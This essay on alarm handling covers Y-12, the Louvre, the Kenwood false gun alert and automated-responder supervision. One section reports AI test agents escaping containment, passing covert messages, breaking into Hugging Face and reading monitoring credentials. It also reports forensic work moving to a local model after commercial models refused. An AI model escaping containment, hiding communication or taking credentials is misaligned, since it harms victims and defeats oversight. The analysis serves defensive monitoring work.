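The protesters cut the third fence, reached the building, defaced it and beat on its wall with a hammer. Officers heard the hammering and assumed it was maintenance. They said later that workers often arrived in the dark without warning. The office that supervised the plant's shifts agreed that roofers and repair crews worked early in the morning, but said there was an approval process that included the guard force's contractor. The Inspector General could not reconcile the two accounts.

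A guard eventually drove up but stayed in the vehicle briefly to take a supervisor's phone call. The guard noticed the protesters only when they walked over and "surrendered", and then let them wander about and take things out of their backpacks. A lieutenant ordered the lockdown, with vehicle barriers, tactical teams and armoured patrols, only after a supervisor had arrived and secured the scene.

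The site's officers explained away or overlooked the alarm, the picture and the noise. Looking at each signal separately makes it easier to see how. Suppose that intruders come on one night in 10,000, that a fence alarm is 20 times as likely with an intruder as without one, and that hammering is only five times as likely, because workers sometimes arrive unannounced.

| Evidence | Probability of an intrusion |
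|---|---|
| One fence alarm | 0.2% |
| Hammering alone | 0.05% |
| Alarms from two fences | 4% |
| Alarms from two fences, and hammering | 17% |

These figures are invented, and the last two rows treat the signals as independent. Still, a person who had only the first or second piece of evidence could in good faith have thought an intrusion very unlikely, while someone who had all of it should have called out the whole guard force. The inquiry doesn't describe anyone combining the evidence. This does not excuse silencing an alarm without looking, because a glance through the viewing glass takes a few seconds and is worthwhile even when the chance of an intrusion is 0.2%.

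### Would one change have stopped the protesters?

The Inspector General pointed to the lost feature, and one security officer said that if it had been working, the guard force would have detected the protesters before they cut the innermost fence. Their view is informed, but the public can't identify the component. Moreover, the sensors had already detected the protesters, and a camera had shown them to an officer who didn't see them. The feature might have helped if it drew attention to a moving figure, but perhaps not if it only supplied another picture.

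Repairing the fixed camera would probably have helped, since a fixed camera shows the alarmed stretch without anyone steering it. But this fix has the same weakness, because someone would still have had to look at the picture thinking it might show an intruder.

A third candidate is a barrier that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the federal agency in charge of the site, dropped from the plans during the building's construction. The Inspector General thinks such barriers would have complicated, delayed or perhaps prevented the intrusion. But delaying intruders helps only when guards are on their way, and nobody had sent any for much of this intrusion.

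The most convincing candidate change is having officers look outside, which costs nothing. An officer stood next to the point of entry, behind a wall with viewing glass, while two people cut a fence outside. If either of the two officers had looked out, the intrusion could well have ended at the second fence. Nobody can be sure, because it was dark and the officers were used to seeing workers there. The evidence for this change is at least direct, because it depends only on where people were standing and what they failed to do.

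Sending a guard at the first alarm comes second. This would not have been new, since visits by officers were already meant to make up for dead cameras. The guard who did come overlooked three people near the vehicle, which counts against this measure. These intruders also gave themselves up, so even a success against them would be little evidence of how the measure would work against an armed group.

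### The nuisance alarms that remained

A senior NNSA security official told the 2012 inquiry that false alarms and too many compensatory measures may have made the guard force complacent. This is one official's opinion, and the inquiry has no figures on how officers responded to alarms on other nights. The explanation is plausible, though, and the follow-up audit indirectly supports it.

The U.S. Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Security Improvements at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (2015) covers Argus, the site's new alarm system, which cost over $50 million. Y-12 was still installing it when the protesters broke in. To save money, the site had connected Argus to the old sensors and wiring cabinets. Argus was more sensitive than the system it replaced, and false and nuisance alarms rose by nearly 25%.

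Y-12 took steps to reduce false and nuisance alarms after the intrusion, but between May 2012 and July 2014 they averaged more than 35% of the alarms that operators dealt with each month. Most of the rest were presumably set off by tests or by staff going about their work, so the chance that any given alarm signalled an intruder must have been close to zero. Operators told the auditors that the constant interruptions made them less efficient.

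The console also made assessment harder. Its maps included clutter such as parking lots, and it labelled places differently from the old system. By October 2011, users had listed almost 200 problems, 36 of them critical to how the system worked. Project managers put these off until Argus was in service, and asked security officials not to bring them up at the daily meetings. Nearly half of the significant problems were still there when the auditors looked. One review estimated that finishing the job would cost about $300 million.

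Y-12 reclassified its cameras as critical within a day of the intrusion and soon repaired the broken one, but another repaired camera failed again within days. Nuisance alarms, which may have led officers to take alarms less seriously, were still a problem two years later.

### Before the theft at the Louvre

The thieves entered the Apollo Gallery, where the crown jewels were on display, through a French window on the side facing the Seine. The museum had removed an outer grille from this window in 2003. Around 2018, it decided not to put the grille back because it believed firefighters needed the access, although nobody had asked them.

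At about that time the jeweller Van Cleef & Arpels audited the gallery's security and described much the same attack the thieves later carried out. The audit recommended glass as strong in the windows as in the display cases, infrared beams along the balcony and a dedicated camera. The museum bought strong display cases, but the new window panes it installed were weaker than the audit advised. According to Portier and Corbière (2026), in *la protection du patrimoine national et la sécurisation des musées*, the report of a parliamentary inquiry, different directorates were in charge of the cases and the windows.

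According to a 2023 police study, the control room also used about ten unconnected programs, so an operator who saw an alarm had to go to a different computer for the camera picture. Staff who asked for new surveillance and alarm equipment were refused because a master plan was going to replace everything. The museum had begun work on that plan in 2017 and expected to finish it in 2033.

Few people at the Louvre expected a robbery in daylight. In 2024, only 3% of the staff who received and supervised visitors had training on theft and intrusion. Their drills dealt with terrorist attacks, in which the first duty is to get the public out.

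### Nine minutes in Paris

France's culture ministry ordered an inquiry two days after the theft. The investigators presented their findings to the Senate on 10 December 2025, then answered questions under oath before the National Assembly in February. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026) records the second hearing. The Paris police prefect, Patrice Faure, testified the same morning, and the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 40* (2026) includes the times the police noted. Together, the two records give this sequence.

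| Time | What happened | What the people on duty knew | Given by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:30 | The thieves park a truck with a lift beside the museum | Nothing, although an outside camera is filming it | Police |
| 9:34 | The window alarm goes off, then those of the display cases | That something has happened in the gallery | Inquiry |
| By 9:35:33 | An attendant radios "violent intrusion", and the control room brings up the gallery camera | That two men with disc cutters are inside, but not how they got in | Inquiry |
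| 9:35:33 | The control room phones the local police station | The police know of a theft, but not the point of entry | Inquiry |
| 9:36 | The control room presses the alarm button linked to police headquarters, and a passing cyclist reports something odd | As before | Inquiry (button), police (cyclist) |
| 9:37 | The police station sends four cars | As before | Police |
| 9:38 | The control room looks at the outside camera | That the thieves came in from the riverside | Inquiry |
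| 9:39 | The first police car arrives | | Police |

Only one of the two cameras near the window was working. It was an old analogue model, but according to Noël Corbin, who heads the ministry's inspectorate, its recording clearly shows the lift going up and the thieves reaching the parapet. The control room had too few screens to show the camera's feed continuously.

The gallery camera did not show the entry point because the window was covered by a blind that protected the wall hangings from light. The thieves had pushed the blind aside and left it down. Guards from Securitas, a private company that patrolled the grounds, heard the radio call but did not learn for more than two minutes that the break-in was on the riverside. This delay is consistent with the control room having checked the outside camera late.

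The police assumed that the thieves had come in through the glass pyramid, the main entrance, and headed there. On the way they passed the thieves, who were leaving. Museum staff then redirected the police to the river. The Securitas guards and the museum's response staff reached the riverside in time to stop the thieves from destroying what they left behind, and DNA from it later helped to identify suspects.

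### Where the accounts differ

The alarm button was pressed at 9:36 according to the inquiry and at 9:37 according to the police. Rounding or mismatched clocks could explain the difference. The time of the phone call is the only one given to the second, so it is probably the most reliable.

The delay between the museum's call and the police dispatch may matter more. The call reached the police station at 9:35:33. Faure testified that the station acted first on the automatic message from the alarm button and sent the cars at 9:37. If both times are right, the delay was about a minute and a half or more. Even if the police clock was a full minute fast, it was close to half a minute. Faure doubted that the police lost any minutes after they arrived, and said that some went around the outside of the museum while others went in to question the staff.

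Some differences in the press are easier to settle.

- ASIS International's *Avoidable Security Failures Enabled Louvre Heist* relays a report that museum staff sent the police to the wrong place. In the sworn version, staff gave no exact place and the police guessed wrong.
- The Pulse of NH's *French watchdog details uncertainty over Louvre security cameras during heist* puts the unwatched camera inside the gallery. The inquiry's authors describe an outside camera, and say that operators did look at the one inside.
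- Newsday calls the inquiry parliamentary. The culture ministry ordered it, and the National Assembly's own inquiry came later.

The best-known figure, that the thieves got away with 30 seconds to spare, is better read as "less than a minute" than as a measurement. Corbin introduced it to the National Assembly with "on dit" ("people say"), and neither hearing's chronology includes a time for the thieves' departure.

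### What could have gained 30 seconds?

Press reports of the Senate hearing differ on whether one improvement would have been enough. Smithsonian Magazine quotes Corbin as saying it would have taken a faster alert *and* a stronger window. Courthouse News lists better cameras, stronger glass *or* better coordination. Under oath, Corbin presented the improvements as separate ways to gain the time. The table adds a fourth, an automatic call to the police.

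| Change | Time it might have gained | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody watches the outside camera from 9:30 | Up to 4 minutes before the window alarm | A lift beside a building looks like building work |
| Window glass as strong as the display cases | Half a minute to 2 minutes | The alarm may start only when the window gives way |
| The control room gives the entry point with the first alert | More than 2 minutes for the Securitas guards | The guards would have met men with disc cutters |
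| The window alarm calls the police by itself | About 2 minutes | The police would also get the false alarms |

Watching the camera would have gained the most time, but only if the operator had recognised a theft. Faure pointed out that people in Paris see vans parked along façades every day. The picture may also have been too poor. Alexis Corbière, who had visited the control room as the National Assembly's rapporteur, said that this camera's image looked like a sort of fog, whereas Corbin found the recording clear. An operator glancing at one screen among many would have had less chance of recognising the theft than an investigator who already knew about it.

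The evidence for stronger glass comes from the robbery. The window held for about three seconds. The display cases, attacked with the same tools, held for more than 30 seconds according to one of the inquiry's investigators and two minutes according to another, and even then the hole was only big enough for the thieves' arms. At the lower figure, similar glass in the window would barely have covered the 30 seconds. The investigators also describe the window's sensor as a contact, and contacts usually respond when a window opens, not when somebody cuts the glass. If this one did, stronger glass would have delayed the thieves before the alarm and given the guards no extra time, unless somebody outside had called in the meantime.

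The call to police could technically have been automatic, since Ramses, the alarm link to police headquarters, can work automatically or by hand. The police send a patrol without anyone checking the alarm first. Louvre staff phoned the local station and then pressed a button. But the police who came drove past the thieves, so two extra minutes without the right location might have changed little.

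Giving the location with the first alert is therefore the strongest candidate. The Securitas guards were already on the grounds, and they lost more than two minutes waiting for the location, which is four times the margin. The museum probably had this information, because the window alarm went off at 9:34 and an alarm of that kind normally identifies the window. The inquiry does not explain why it didn't reach the guards. It is less certain that arriving in time would have saved the jewels. Corbin said only that the guards or police could have prevented the escape, and a confrontation between private guards and robbers carrying power tools, with visitors nearby, could have ended worse than a theft.

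### Discounted alarms and lost seconds

People at Y-12 received the information at once but didn't believe it. At the Louvre, an attendant saw the thieves and the control room phoned the police 30 to 90 seconds after the window alarm. The lost seconds came afterwards, while staff were finding the right picture and telling people where to go.

A faster alarm system would not have helped at Y-12, where the guard force knew of the alarms immediately but did too little. After 9:35, nobody at the Louvre doubted that a robbery was under way, so more suspicious operators would have made little difference from then on.

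Automation could have helped at both sites. At Y-12, a rule that sent a guard whenever alarms came from two neighbouring fences would have taken the decision away from people who had grown used to dismissing alarms. The Louvre needed something simpler, a console that showed the nearest camera's view beside each alarm and sent the alarm's location to the guards. At the invented site in the first section, showing pictures with the alarm saved 40 seconds, more than the margin at the Louvre.

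The Louvre is responding mostly with new equipment. The plans presented at a later Assemblée nationale hearing included a new control room in October 2026, perimeter cameras in early 2027 and a security coordinator. These measures fit what went wrong in 2025, but if the new cameras produce many false alarms, the museum could end up with Y-12's problem instead.

### What hindsight hides

Readers of these accounts know which alarm was real, but the officers at Y-12 did not. They had heard night workers before, and each time they had been right to carry on. The inquiry doesn't count those nights, so nobody can say how unreasonable it was to guess that the hammering came from workers. The broken camera had been out for about 180 nights without incident, and each of them made the repair look less urgent.

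The warnings also look clearer afterwards than they did at the time. Van Cleef & Arpels had identified the windows the thieves later used. But another audit of the Louvre, in 2017, gave every weakness it found the highest priority, so managers couldn't use it to decide what to fix first. The museum's own risk register scored intrusion at 8 out of 64, in the green zone, down from 12 in 2023. A further audit criticised the shortage of screens in August 2025, too late for the museum to rebuild its control room before the October break-in.

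Good ratings had also hidden the problem at Y-12. Two months before the intrusion, a federal assessment found that the site's systems gave a high probability of detecting intruders. That was correct, and the alarms went off during the intrusion. But the assessment covered only the alarm system, and nobody had tested whether an officer would look out of the window to check an alarm.

Asking what would have stopped these intruders also assumes that they would have behaved the same way against different defenses. Thieves who saw a grille on the Apollo Gallery might have picked another window or another museum. Intruders are less likely to plan around a change in what guards do after an alarm, because it is harder to see from the street. This is a further reason to prefer the glance through the viewing glass and the prompt location to the stronger barriers.

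Some of the evidence is also less reliable than one might expect from official inquiries. The Inspector General's inquiry took a month, and the French inquiry took two weeks. Both relied heavily on interviews with people who had reason to justify their own conduct, and the French investigators found some staff still in shock days later.

Finally, both cases are well documented because the defence failed. An inspector general doesn't write a report when a guard checks a dark stretch of fence, finds somebody with bolt cutters and calls for help. These two cases can show how faults and habits combine, but not how often a site with the same faults avoids a breach.

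## Getting alarms and cancellations to the right person

At Y-12 and the Louvre, people were on duty to hear the alarms. Many network teams have nobody at a console at night or at weekends, so the monitoring software has to contact someone, get a response and send a cancellation if the alarm turns out to be false.

This handover failed in opposite ways in two recent incidents. In July 2026, monitors at the AI company Hugging Face picked up signs of an intrusion over a weekend, but the signals were never rated severe enough to wake anyone. In October 2025, reviewers dismissed a false alarm at a Maryland school within two minutes, but armed police still came.

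### How an alarm reaches someone who is asleep

Severity rules sort alarms into levels. A low alarm might go into a weekly report, a medium one might wait for the next working day, and a high one triggers a page, a message meant to wake somebody. The person paged presses a button to acknowledge it, which stops the ringing and records who has taken charge. If nobody acknowledges the page before a timer runs out, the software escalates by paging a second person, and then perhaps a manager. Whoever answers assesses the alarm and either starts the full response or cancels the alarm.

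Suppose each person on call acknowledges a night-time page within five minutes 80% of the time. If two people are paged in turn, someone answers within 10 minutes 96% of the time, and adding a third person raises this to 99.2% within 15 minutes. But if the paging service fails 2% of the time, the rate can't exceed 98% however many people are on call, so a second route, such as a call through another phone company, helps more than a fourth person. An acknowledgement also means only that someone woke up, so the assessment needs its own timer.

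This wait is part of the review time in the act-or-ask rule. In the earlier payment server example, isolating the server at once was better than waiting if a review took more than 56 minutes. Allowing up to 15 minutes to get an answer and 20 to assess the alarm, a review takes at most 35 minutes, so the company can leave the decision to a person even at night, unless alarms wait until morning.

The severity rules are the hardest part to get right. A rule that rates each signal separately can rate several as medium even when together they are strong evidence of an intrusion, as with the fence alarms and the hammering at Y-12. One remedy is to page someone whenever two signals concern the same server within an hour. If 1,000 servers produce 100 medium signals a day at random, this would cause about three false pages a week, which most teams could tolerate. Software updates can set off several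 monitors on one server, so the rule would also need a list of planned maintenance.

### A weekend inside Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The intruders were AI agents that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing for hacking ability. They escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for material that would help them pass the test.

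Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which summarizes the company's detailed reconstruction, gives a daily count.

| Day (July 2026) | Recovered actions |
|---|---|
| Thursday 9 | 3,779 |
| Friday 10 | 1,135 |
| Saturday 11 | 7,677 |
| Sunday 12 | 3,892 |
| Monday 13 | 1,130 |

On Thursday and Friday, the agents were mostly escaping from OpenAI and looking for a way into Hugging Face. Hugging Face estimates that they spent roughly two and a half days inside its systems, in a passage quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. About two thirds of all the actions took place on the weekend, and on Saturday the agents averaged one every 11 seconds. The last action came at 14:14 UTC on Monday, after the security team had cut network access.

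Several layers of Hugging Face's security had produced signals by then. According to noze, the signals' severity didn't rise as it should have, and they were never combined during the attack.

No operator could have judged an action every 11 seconds, but the defenders had more time than that pace suggests. In a technical report on the incident, OpenAI says the agents took just under 13 hours to get from running code on one Hugging Face server to administrator-level control across several groups of servers. With the three-person chain described above, somebody would almost certainly have answered a high-severity alarm within 15 minutes. Paging someone is too slow to stop an intruder who moves on in 27 seconds, but it might have brought someone in before these agents gained that control, provided the monitors raised an alarm early in those 13 hours.

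Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a high-severity signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. It says it also improved detection, which matters just as much because faster paging doesn't help if a signal stays at medium severity.

### Two accounts of the same detection

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) gives a more flattering account. It credits the discovery to AI-assisted detection, in which a language model sorts security records, and says that correlating the signals flagged the break-in. The later timeline, however, says that correlation was missing during the attack.

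Both can be true if the software connected the signals late. The first account says the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which fits a response that began on the Monday. But someone who read only that account would probably have concluded that AI caught the intruder promptly. The main hint that it hadn't was a promise, in a list of fixes, to page people on any day of the week.

Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the account changed because the evidence did, and that the first notice was suitably cautious about the damage. This is fair for the damage, which took time to work out, but less convincing for the detection. The company had already changed its paging by 16 July, so it presumably knew that the old arrangement had failed.

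The benefit of AI is clearer in the investigation. Language models reconstructed the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events in hours, where Hugging Face would have expected days. The first models the company tried were commercial ones running on their providers' computers. Their safety filters blocked the requests because attack records look much the same whether an investigator or an attacker submits them. noze identifies these models as Claude Opus and Fable, made by Anthropic. The responders switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose files anyone can download, and ran it on their own machines. This also kept the attack records and the stolen credentials inside the company.

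Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it, and adds that it isn't arguing against safety measures on commercial models. The same problem could arise earlier, when a language model judges incoming alarms. If the model refuses because an alarm contains attack commands, the software should mark the alarm as high severity and send it to a person, because the refusal is some evidence of an attack.

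### Eight weeks of signals at OpenAI

OpenAI had signs of trouble long before Hugging Face did. The table is based on OpenAI's technical report and measures each delay up to 17:37 UTC on 19 July, when OpenAI's responders began stopping the tests.

| Signal | Who had it | What they did | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May: agents leave each other messages in a shared file service and reach the internet without permission | An internal team | Observed it, but the leaders who handled the July alarm didn't know | 54 days |
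| 27 June: a monitor flags suspicious activity in the research network | On-call staff | Traced it to a test and advised that the test needn't stop | 22 days |
| 5 July: an alarm follows the collapse of the file service | Incident responders | Took the service offline and repaired it; tests resumed on 7 July | 14 days |
| 19 July: a monitor flags unusual activity involving credentials | Incident responders | Investigated, then began stopping the tests | 5 h 34 min |

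Counting from late May, OpenAI took almost eight weeks to discover that its own models were responsible. Early press estimates were much lower. The Decoder, relying on Reuters, counted at least a week between the first signs and the discovery. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) rightly treats the breach as a failure of response as well as of containment.

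The four signals ran into different problems. The information from May apparently stayed with the people who had noticed it. In a WIRED article reposted by Fast Feed, OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, says the security side wasn't aware of the agents' covert communication in early July. OpenAI partly explains this by saying that such behaviour doesn't always fit its categories of "safety" and "security" incidents. An employee who sees something that fits neither category may not know whom to tell, so a severity rule needs a default recipient for these cases.

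On Saturday 27 June, the alarm reached people, and they investigated it. Their advice in effect cancelled the alarm, and nobody reconsidered it until the file service collapsed after another week of activity. A cancellation should lapse if the same source keeps causing trouble, and whoever handles the next alarm should see the earlier decision and the reason for it. On 5 July, the responders fixed the immediate fault without knowing what the message board meant.

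The delay on 19 July was the shortest, but it still gave agents time to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors. They read the secrets 2 hours and 40 minutes after the alarm.

OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when a monitor flags worrying behaviour by its models, and the most severe alarms page people at any hour. If they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Under that timetable, staff would have paused the 19 July tests by about 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the secrets.

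The new rule also requires staff to have a good reason to let a test continue. In June, they let the test run because they saw no need to stop it. This change may matter more than paging staff sooner, because an earlier page alone would have left them with the same choice they had on 27 June. OpenAI says its current monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI refined its review methods with hindsight from this incident.

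The alarm also had to cross from one company to the other. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. As Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts, it learned the truth on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them. (California has since sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that it ignored or missed warning signs, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026); a later section deals with liability.)

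### A cancelled alarm at Kenwood High School

Baltimore County's schools use Omnilert, a program that searches their security camera images for guns. When it flags something, trained staff in the school system's safety office look at the image and either cancel the alarm or validate it and notify the police. Other administrators get the same alarms and cancellations, but only to keep them informed.

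Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives this timeline for Monday 20 October.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert flags a possible gun at Kenwood High School |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | Two school safety officials and a school safety facilitator from the county police review the alarm and cancel it |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alarm to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
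| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The "gun" was a crisp packet held by 16-year-old Taki Allen. He told reporters that about eight police cars came and that officers pointed guns, ordered him to his knees and handcuffed him, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

The reviewers had cancelled the alarm 17 minutes before the police arrived. Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated why the cancellation didn't help, and The Baltimore Banner describes the findings. The principal had opened the alarm in a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the picture. Someone zooming in on a phone can easily overlook a second text cancelling the alarm. The principal noticed the cancellation only after trying to contact safety staff and hearing from the police that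 they had cleared the grounds.

If the attempt to contact the safety staff came before the 7:17 call, Kenwood was also partly a case of an unanswered call. The school system now tells administrators to take concerns directly to the executive director of school safety or the executive director of schools, which works only if one of them answers.

Fifteen people received the notification, five from the schools and ten from the county police, who also had a representative among the reviewers. The police still sent officers to an alarm that was 11 minutes out of date when the principal reported it.

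The Inspector General also found that the school system loses control over alarm notifications once the police are involved. The safety office can cancel an alarm in its own software, but it can't recall a patrol car. The message had also changed by the time officers responded, from a program's tentative identification of an object on camera to "a suspicious person with a weapon", which sounds like something a witness saw.

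The cancellation was the most useful information anyone had that evening, but the officers apparently did not have it. If they had, they would have had good reason to doubt the original alarm more. Omnilert has sent the school system thousands of alarms, and fewer than 1% needed the police. If 1% are real, and reviewers recognise 95% of the guns and cancel 98% of the false alarms, the chance that a cancelled alarm involved a gun is about 1 in 2,000.

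### What each side said about the detector

School officials said at first that Omnilert had worked as intended. The company told The Baltimore Banner that the lighting on the packet and other problems with the image made the packet look like a gun. The Inspector General concluded instead that the software had reacted to the position and movement of Allen's hand. When police showed Allen the picture, he didn't think it looked like a gun.

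According to Particle.news' *False AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag Prompts Review of School Surveillance*, the superintendent and the company defended the system by saying that people verify its alarms, and the police said that officers had responded proportionally to the information they had. Both statements are defensible. A person did check the alarm, but the result didn't reach the armed officers.

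Allen's family suspects racial bias. The Inspector General found none in the software, which analyzes objects and doesn't factor in race. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, doubts that finding. He also asks whether the principal would have called the police about white students, a question that can't be settled by examining the software.

The Inspector General recommended training twice a year, a review of how many people get alarms, and using Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees an alarm in the same format. The school system accepted the recommendations and retrained its administrators in November, which was necessary because it could not produce attendance logs for the original training. The app is probably a better remedy than training, because it puts the word "cancelled" across the picture, where it is hard to miss. Even a well-trained principal can miss a text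 while studying the picture.

### For action or for information

Baltimore County's procedure separated the people who decide from those who are only informed, but both groups got the alarm. A principal who receives a picture of a possible gunman "for awareness" will naturally want to act on it.

A message sent only for information should therefore say who is deciding and what the recipient should do in the meantime. For a school, it might read: "The safety office is checking this and will update you within three minutes. If you can see a gun yourself, call 911." Principals can still act on what they know first-hand, without second-guessing a blurry image.

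The school system could also wait and tell principals only about validated alarms. At Kenwood, the principal would then have heard nothing, and Allen would have been left alone. In a real attack, however, waiting could delay the principal in locking the outside doors by up to two minutes. Fewer than one alarm in 100 needs the police, so the delay would rarely matter, but it would matter most in the worst case. Sending the alarm at once with a safe instruction, such as locking doors against entry, keeps most of the benefit.

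Network teams face a similar choice about whether to copy managers into every alarm. A manager who calls the operator for news during an assessment slows the assessment down. A shared status page showing who is handling the alarm and what they have found spares the operator those calls.

### Should people have to acknowledge a cancellation?

Software usually repeats an alarm until someone acknowledges it, but it may send a cancellation only once, without waiting for acknowledgment. The sender then can't tell who still believes the alarm.

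Requiring an acknowledgement from all 15 recipients would mean 45,000 button presses for, say, 3,000 alarms. Almost all would be unnecessary, and people would soon press the button without reading. It makes more sense to ask only those who have opened the alarm and could act on it. If the principal had opened the alarm at 7:05 and not acknowledged the cancellation by 7:08, a reviewer could have phoned then, nine minutes before the principal's own call.

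Once police or guards are on their way, the reviewer should cancel by calling the dispatcher, not just by sending a text. The dispatcher repeats the cancellation back and radios it to the officers. The precinct can help by calling the safety office whenever it hears of a camera alarm. The call need not delay anyone, because officers can already be driving. At Kenwood, officers arrived six minutes after the principal's report, which was long enough for such a call.

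The officers may still want to check, and sometimes they should, because reviewers make mistakes. But if the officers know that three people examined the picture and saw no gun, they can approach a teenager differently than if they expected an armed suspect.

On a network, the operator also has to consider who sent the cancellation, because an intruder who controls an operator's account could cancel the alarms about the intrusion. The secrets read at OpenAI on 19 July show that credentials for the monitoring equipment can be within an intruder's reach. For the most severe alarms, it is therefore sensible to require a second person to confirm the cancellation from a different account. Nuclear plants similarly require both alarm stations to agree before anyone changes a sensor's status.

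### Wide or narrow distribution

Omnilert describes its product as alerting a designated person or team. Baltimore County sent the Kenwood alarm to 15 people, which had some advantages. Somebody was likely to be awake, and a person at the school may know things that a remote reviewer doesn't.

Each extra recipient is another person who can act on an alarm after its cancellation, and an unnecessary call to the police can lead to a child being held at gunpoint. Suppose the chance that a recipient causes such a call is only one in 10,000 per alarm. Over 3,000 alarms, 12 people who receive them only for information would cause 3.6 unnecessary calls on average, and two such people would cause 0.6. The true rate may well be lower, since Kenwood is the only such case in these accounts.

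Sending an alarm to many people can also make an answer less likely. If it rings on 15 phones, each owner may assume someone else is dealing with it. A chain that pages one person at a time avoids this, because everybody knows whose turn it is. If many people get frequent false alarms, they also all learn to ignore the system.

At OpenAI, one team knew something in May that the incident leaders didn't know in July. The leaders needed to be able to find that team's observation when they investigated the alarm on 5 July. A shared record of past signals, searchable by anyone who handles an incident, would have made that possible, and less clumsily than paging more people in May.

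The best arrangement is therefore probably to page one person at a time, who is responsible for acting, and to let everyone else with a legitimate interest look up the alarm's current state, including any cancellation. A school also needs to keep the group who can look up its records small, because they contain pictures of children.

### When nobody answers

If the last person in the paging chain doesn't respond, the organisation can either let the alarm wait or follow a plan it made beforehand.

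OpenAI is building tools to end a test automatically if the people it pages don't respond within a short time. This is a good default for a test, because a wrongful stop only wastes some computing time and staff can run the test again. The stop is authorised in advance, but the timer gives people the first chance to decide. The tools must not depend on the systems the agents are attacking, or the agents could disable them before the time runs out.

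For a school, the default is much harder to choose. The software could call the police if no reviewer looks at a gun alarm within two minutes. If we apply the threshold for raising the alarm to this decision, a 1% chance of a real gun justifies calling the police only if missing a gunman is more than 99 times as bad as sending armed officers to an innocent student. Many parents would say that it is. But fewer than 1% of the alarms needed police, and if the true share is one in 1,000, missing a gunman has to be more than 999 times as bad. An unnecessary call can also do considerable harm. A month after the Kenwood incident, Allen was in therapy and avoided the benches where police had detained him.

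Sending an unanswered alarm to a second team of reviewers is a better default than dropping it or calling the police, and a county with thousands of cameras can presumably afford a second team in the evening. If that team doesn't answer either, the software could lock the outside doors against entry, call the police, and report that a camera program has flagged a possible gun but nobody has checked the picture yet.

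## Supervising and stopping an automated response

Once an automated responder starts isolating computers or locking doors, the operator has to supervise it as well as judge alarms. The responder is usually right, and the operator doesn't need to intervene. When it is wrong, the operator has to stop it and repair the damage, perhaps while a real intruder is still inside.

### What the supervisor does

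To follow the responder, the supervisor needs a live list of its actions, showing each action's target, its time and the alarm that triggered it. A running count also helps, because isolating one laptop is routine, but isolating thirty in a minute means either a large attack or a large mistake.

To tell a false alarm from a real attack, the supervisor can look for something harmless that the targets share. If all thirty laptops installed the same update that morning, the update probably set off the monitor. Phone calls from people who can't work are another clue.

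The supervisor can stop the responder by freezing it, which prevents new actions but leaves existing ones in place, or can also reverse everything it has done. Freezing is usually the better first step, because a few of the thirty laptops may really be infected. If only one rule is misfiring, switching off just that rule is better still. The stop control needs its own connection to the responder, in case the responder has cut off the supervisor's computer. A mechanical key serves the same purpose for a locked door.

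The supervisor then checks the machines people need most for signs of infection before reconnecting them, and takes over any containment that is still necessary. This is hard for someone who rarely does it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies an argument that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to step in.

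Restarting the responder needs a separate decision. OpenAI resumed its tests two days after the file service collapsed, before the people handling the incident knew what another team had seen agents doing there in May. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) proposes automatic stop conditions for such tests and would let them resume only on fresh evidence that they are safe. Nobody has tested the scheme yet, but the principle also suits a responder that has just isolated thirty uncompromised laptops.

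### The stop-time test

A supervisor can prevent serious harm only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to stop < time to serious harm

Suppose an automated responder wrongly isolates one computer every two seconds. The supervisor needs 90 seconds to notice, 70 to understand what is happening, 40 to decide, and 20 to find and use the stop control. In those 220 seconds, the responder isolates 110 computers. Four help desk workers, each taking five minutes per computer, would need about two and a quarter hours to reconnect them.

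Suppose also that the company can manage without 20 computers for an hour but not without 50. Serious harm then begins after 100 seconds, and the supervisor is two minutes too late. Training might shorten some of the steps, but noticing alone takes nearly all the available time.

| Change | Computers isolated before the responder stops |
|---|---|
| None | 110 |
| The supervisor is twice as fast | 55 |
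| The responder may isolate at most 20 without fresh approval | 20 |
| The responder may isolate at most one a minute | 3 |

With the cap of 20, the responder stops after 40 seconds, before the supervisor has noticed anything. It would stop there even with no one watching, and the help desk could reconnect all 20 computers in 25 minutes. The limit of one a minute works even better in this case, but it would be too slow to contain an intruder who moves between machines in 27 seconds.

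The cap's scope and time period both matter. If five rules each have their own cap of 20, the responder can isolate 100 computers before it needs human approval. A cap of 20 an hour allows 480 a day, so a mistake that nobody notices over a weekend could isolate hundreds of computers.

In a building, the time to serious harm can be much shorter. At the hypothetical site, guards reach the intruder with 10 seconds to spare when camera images speed up assessment. If an automatic door locks in front of them by mistake, no supervisor will notice the error, understand it and release the door in that time. The guards therefore need a key or card that opens every door on their route.

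### What it took to reverse real mistakes

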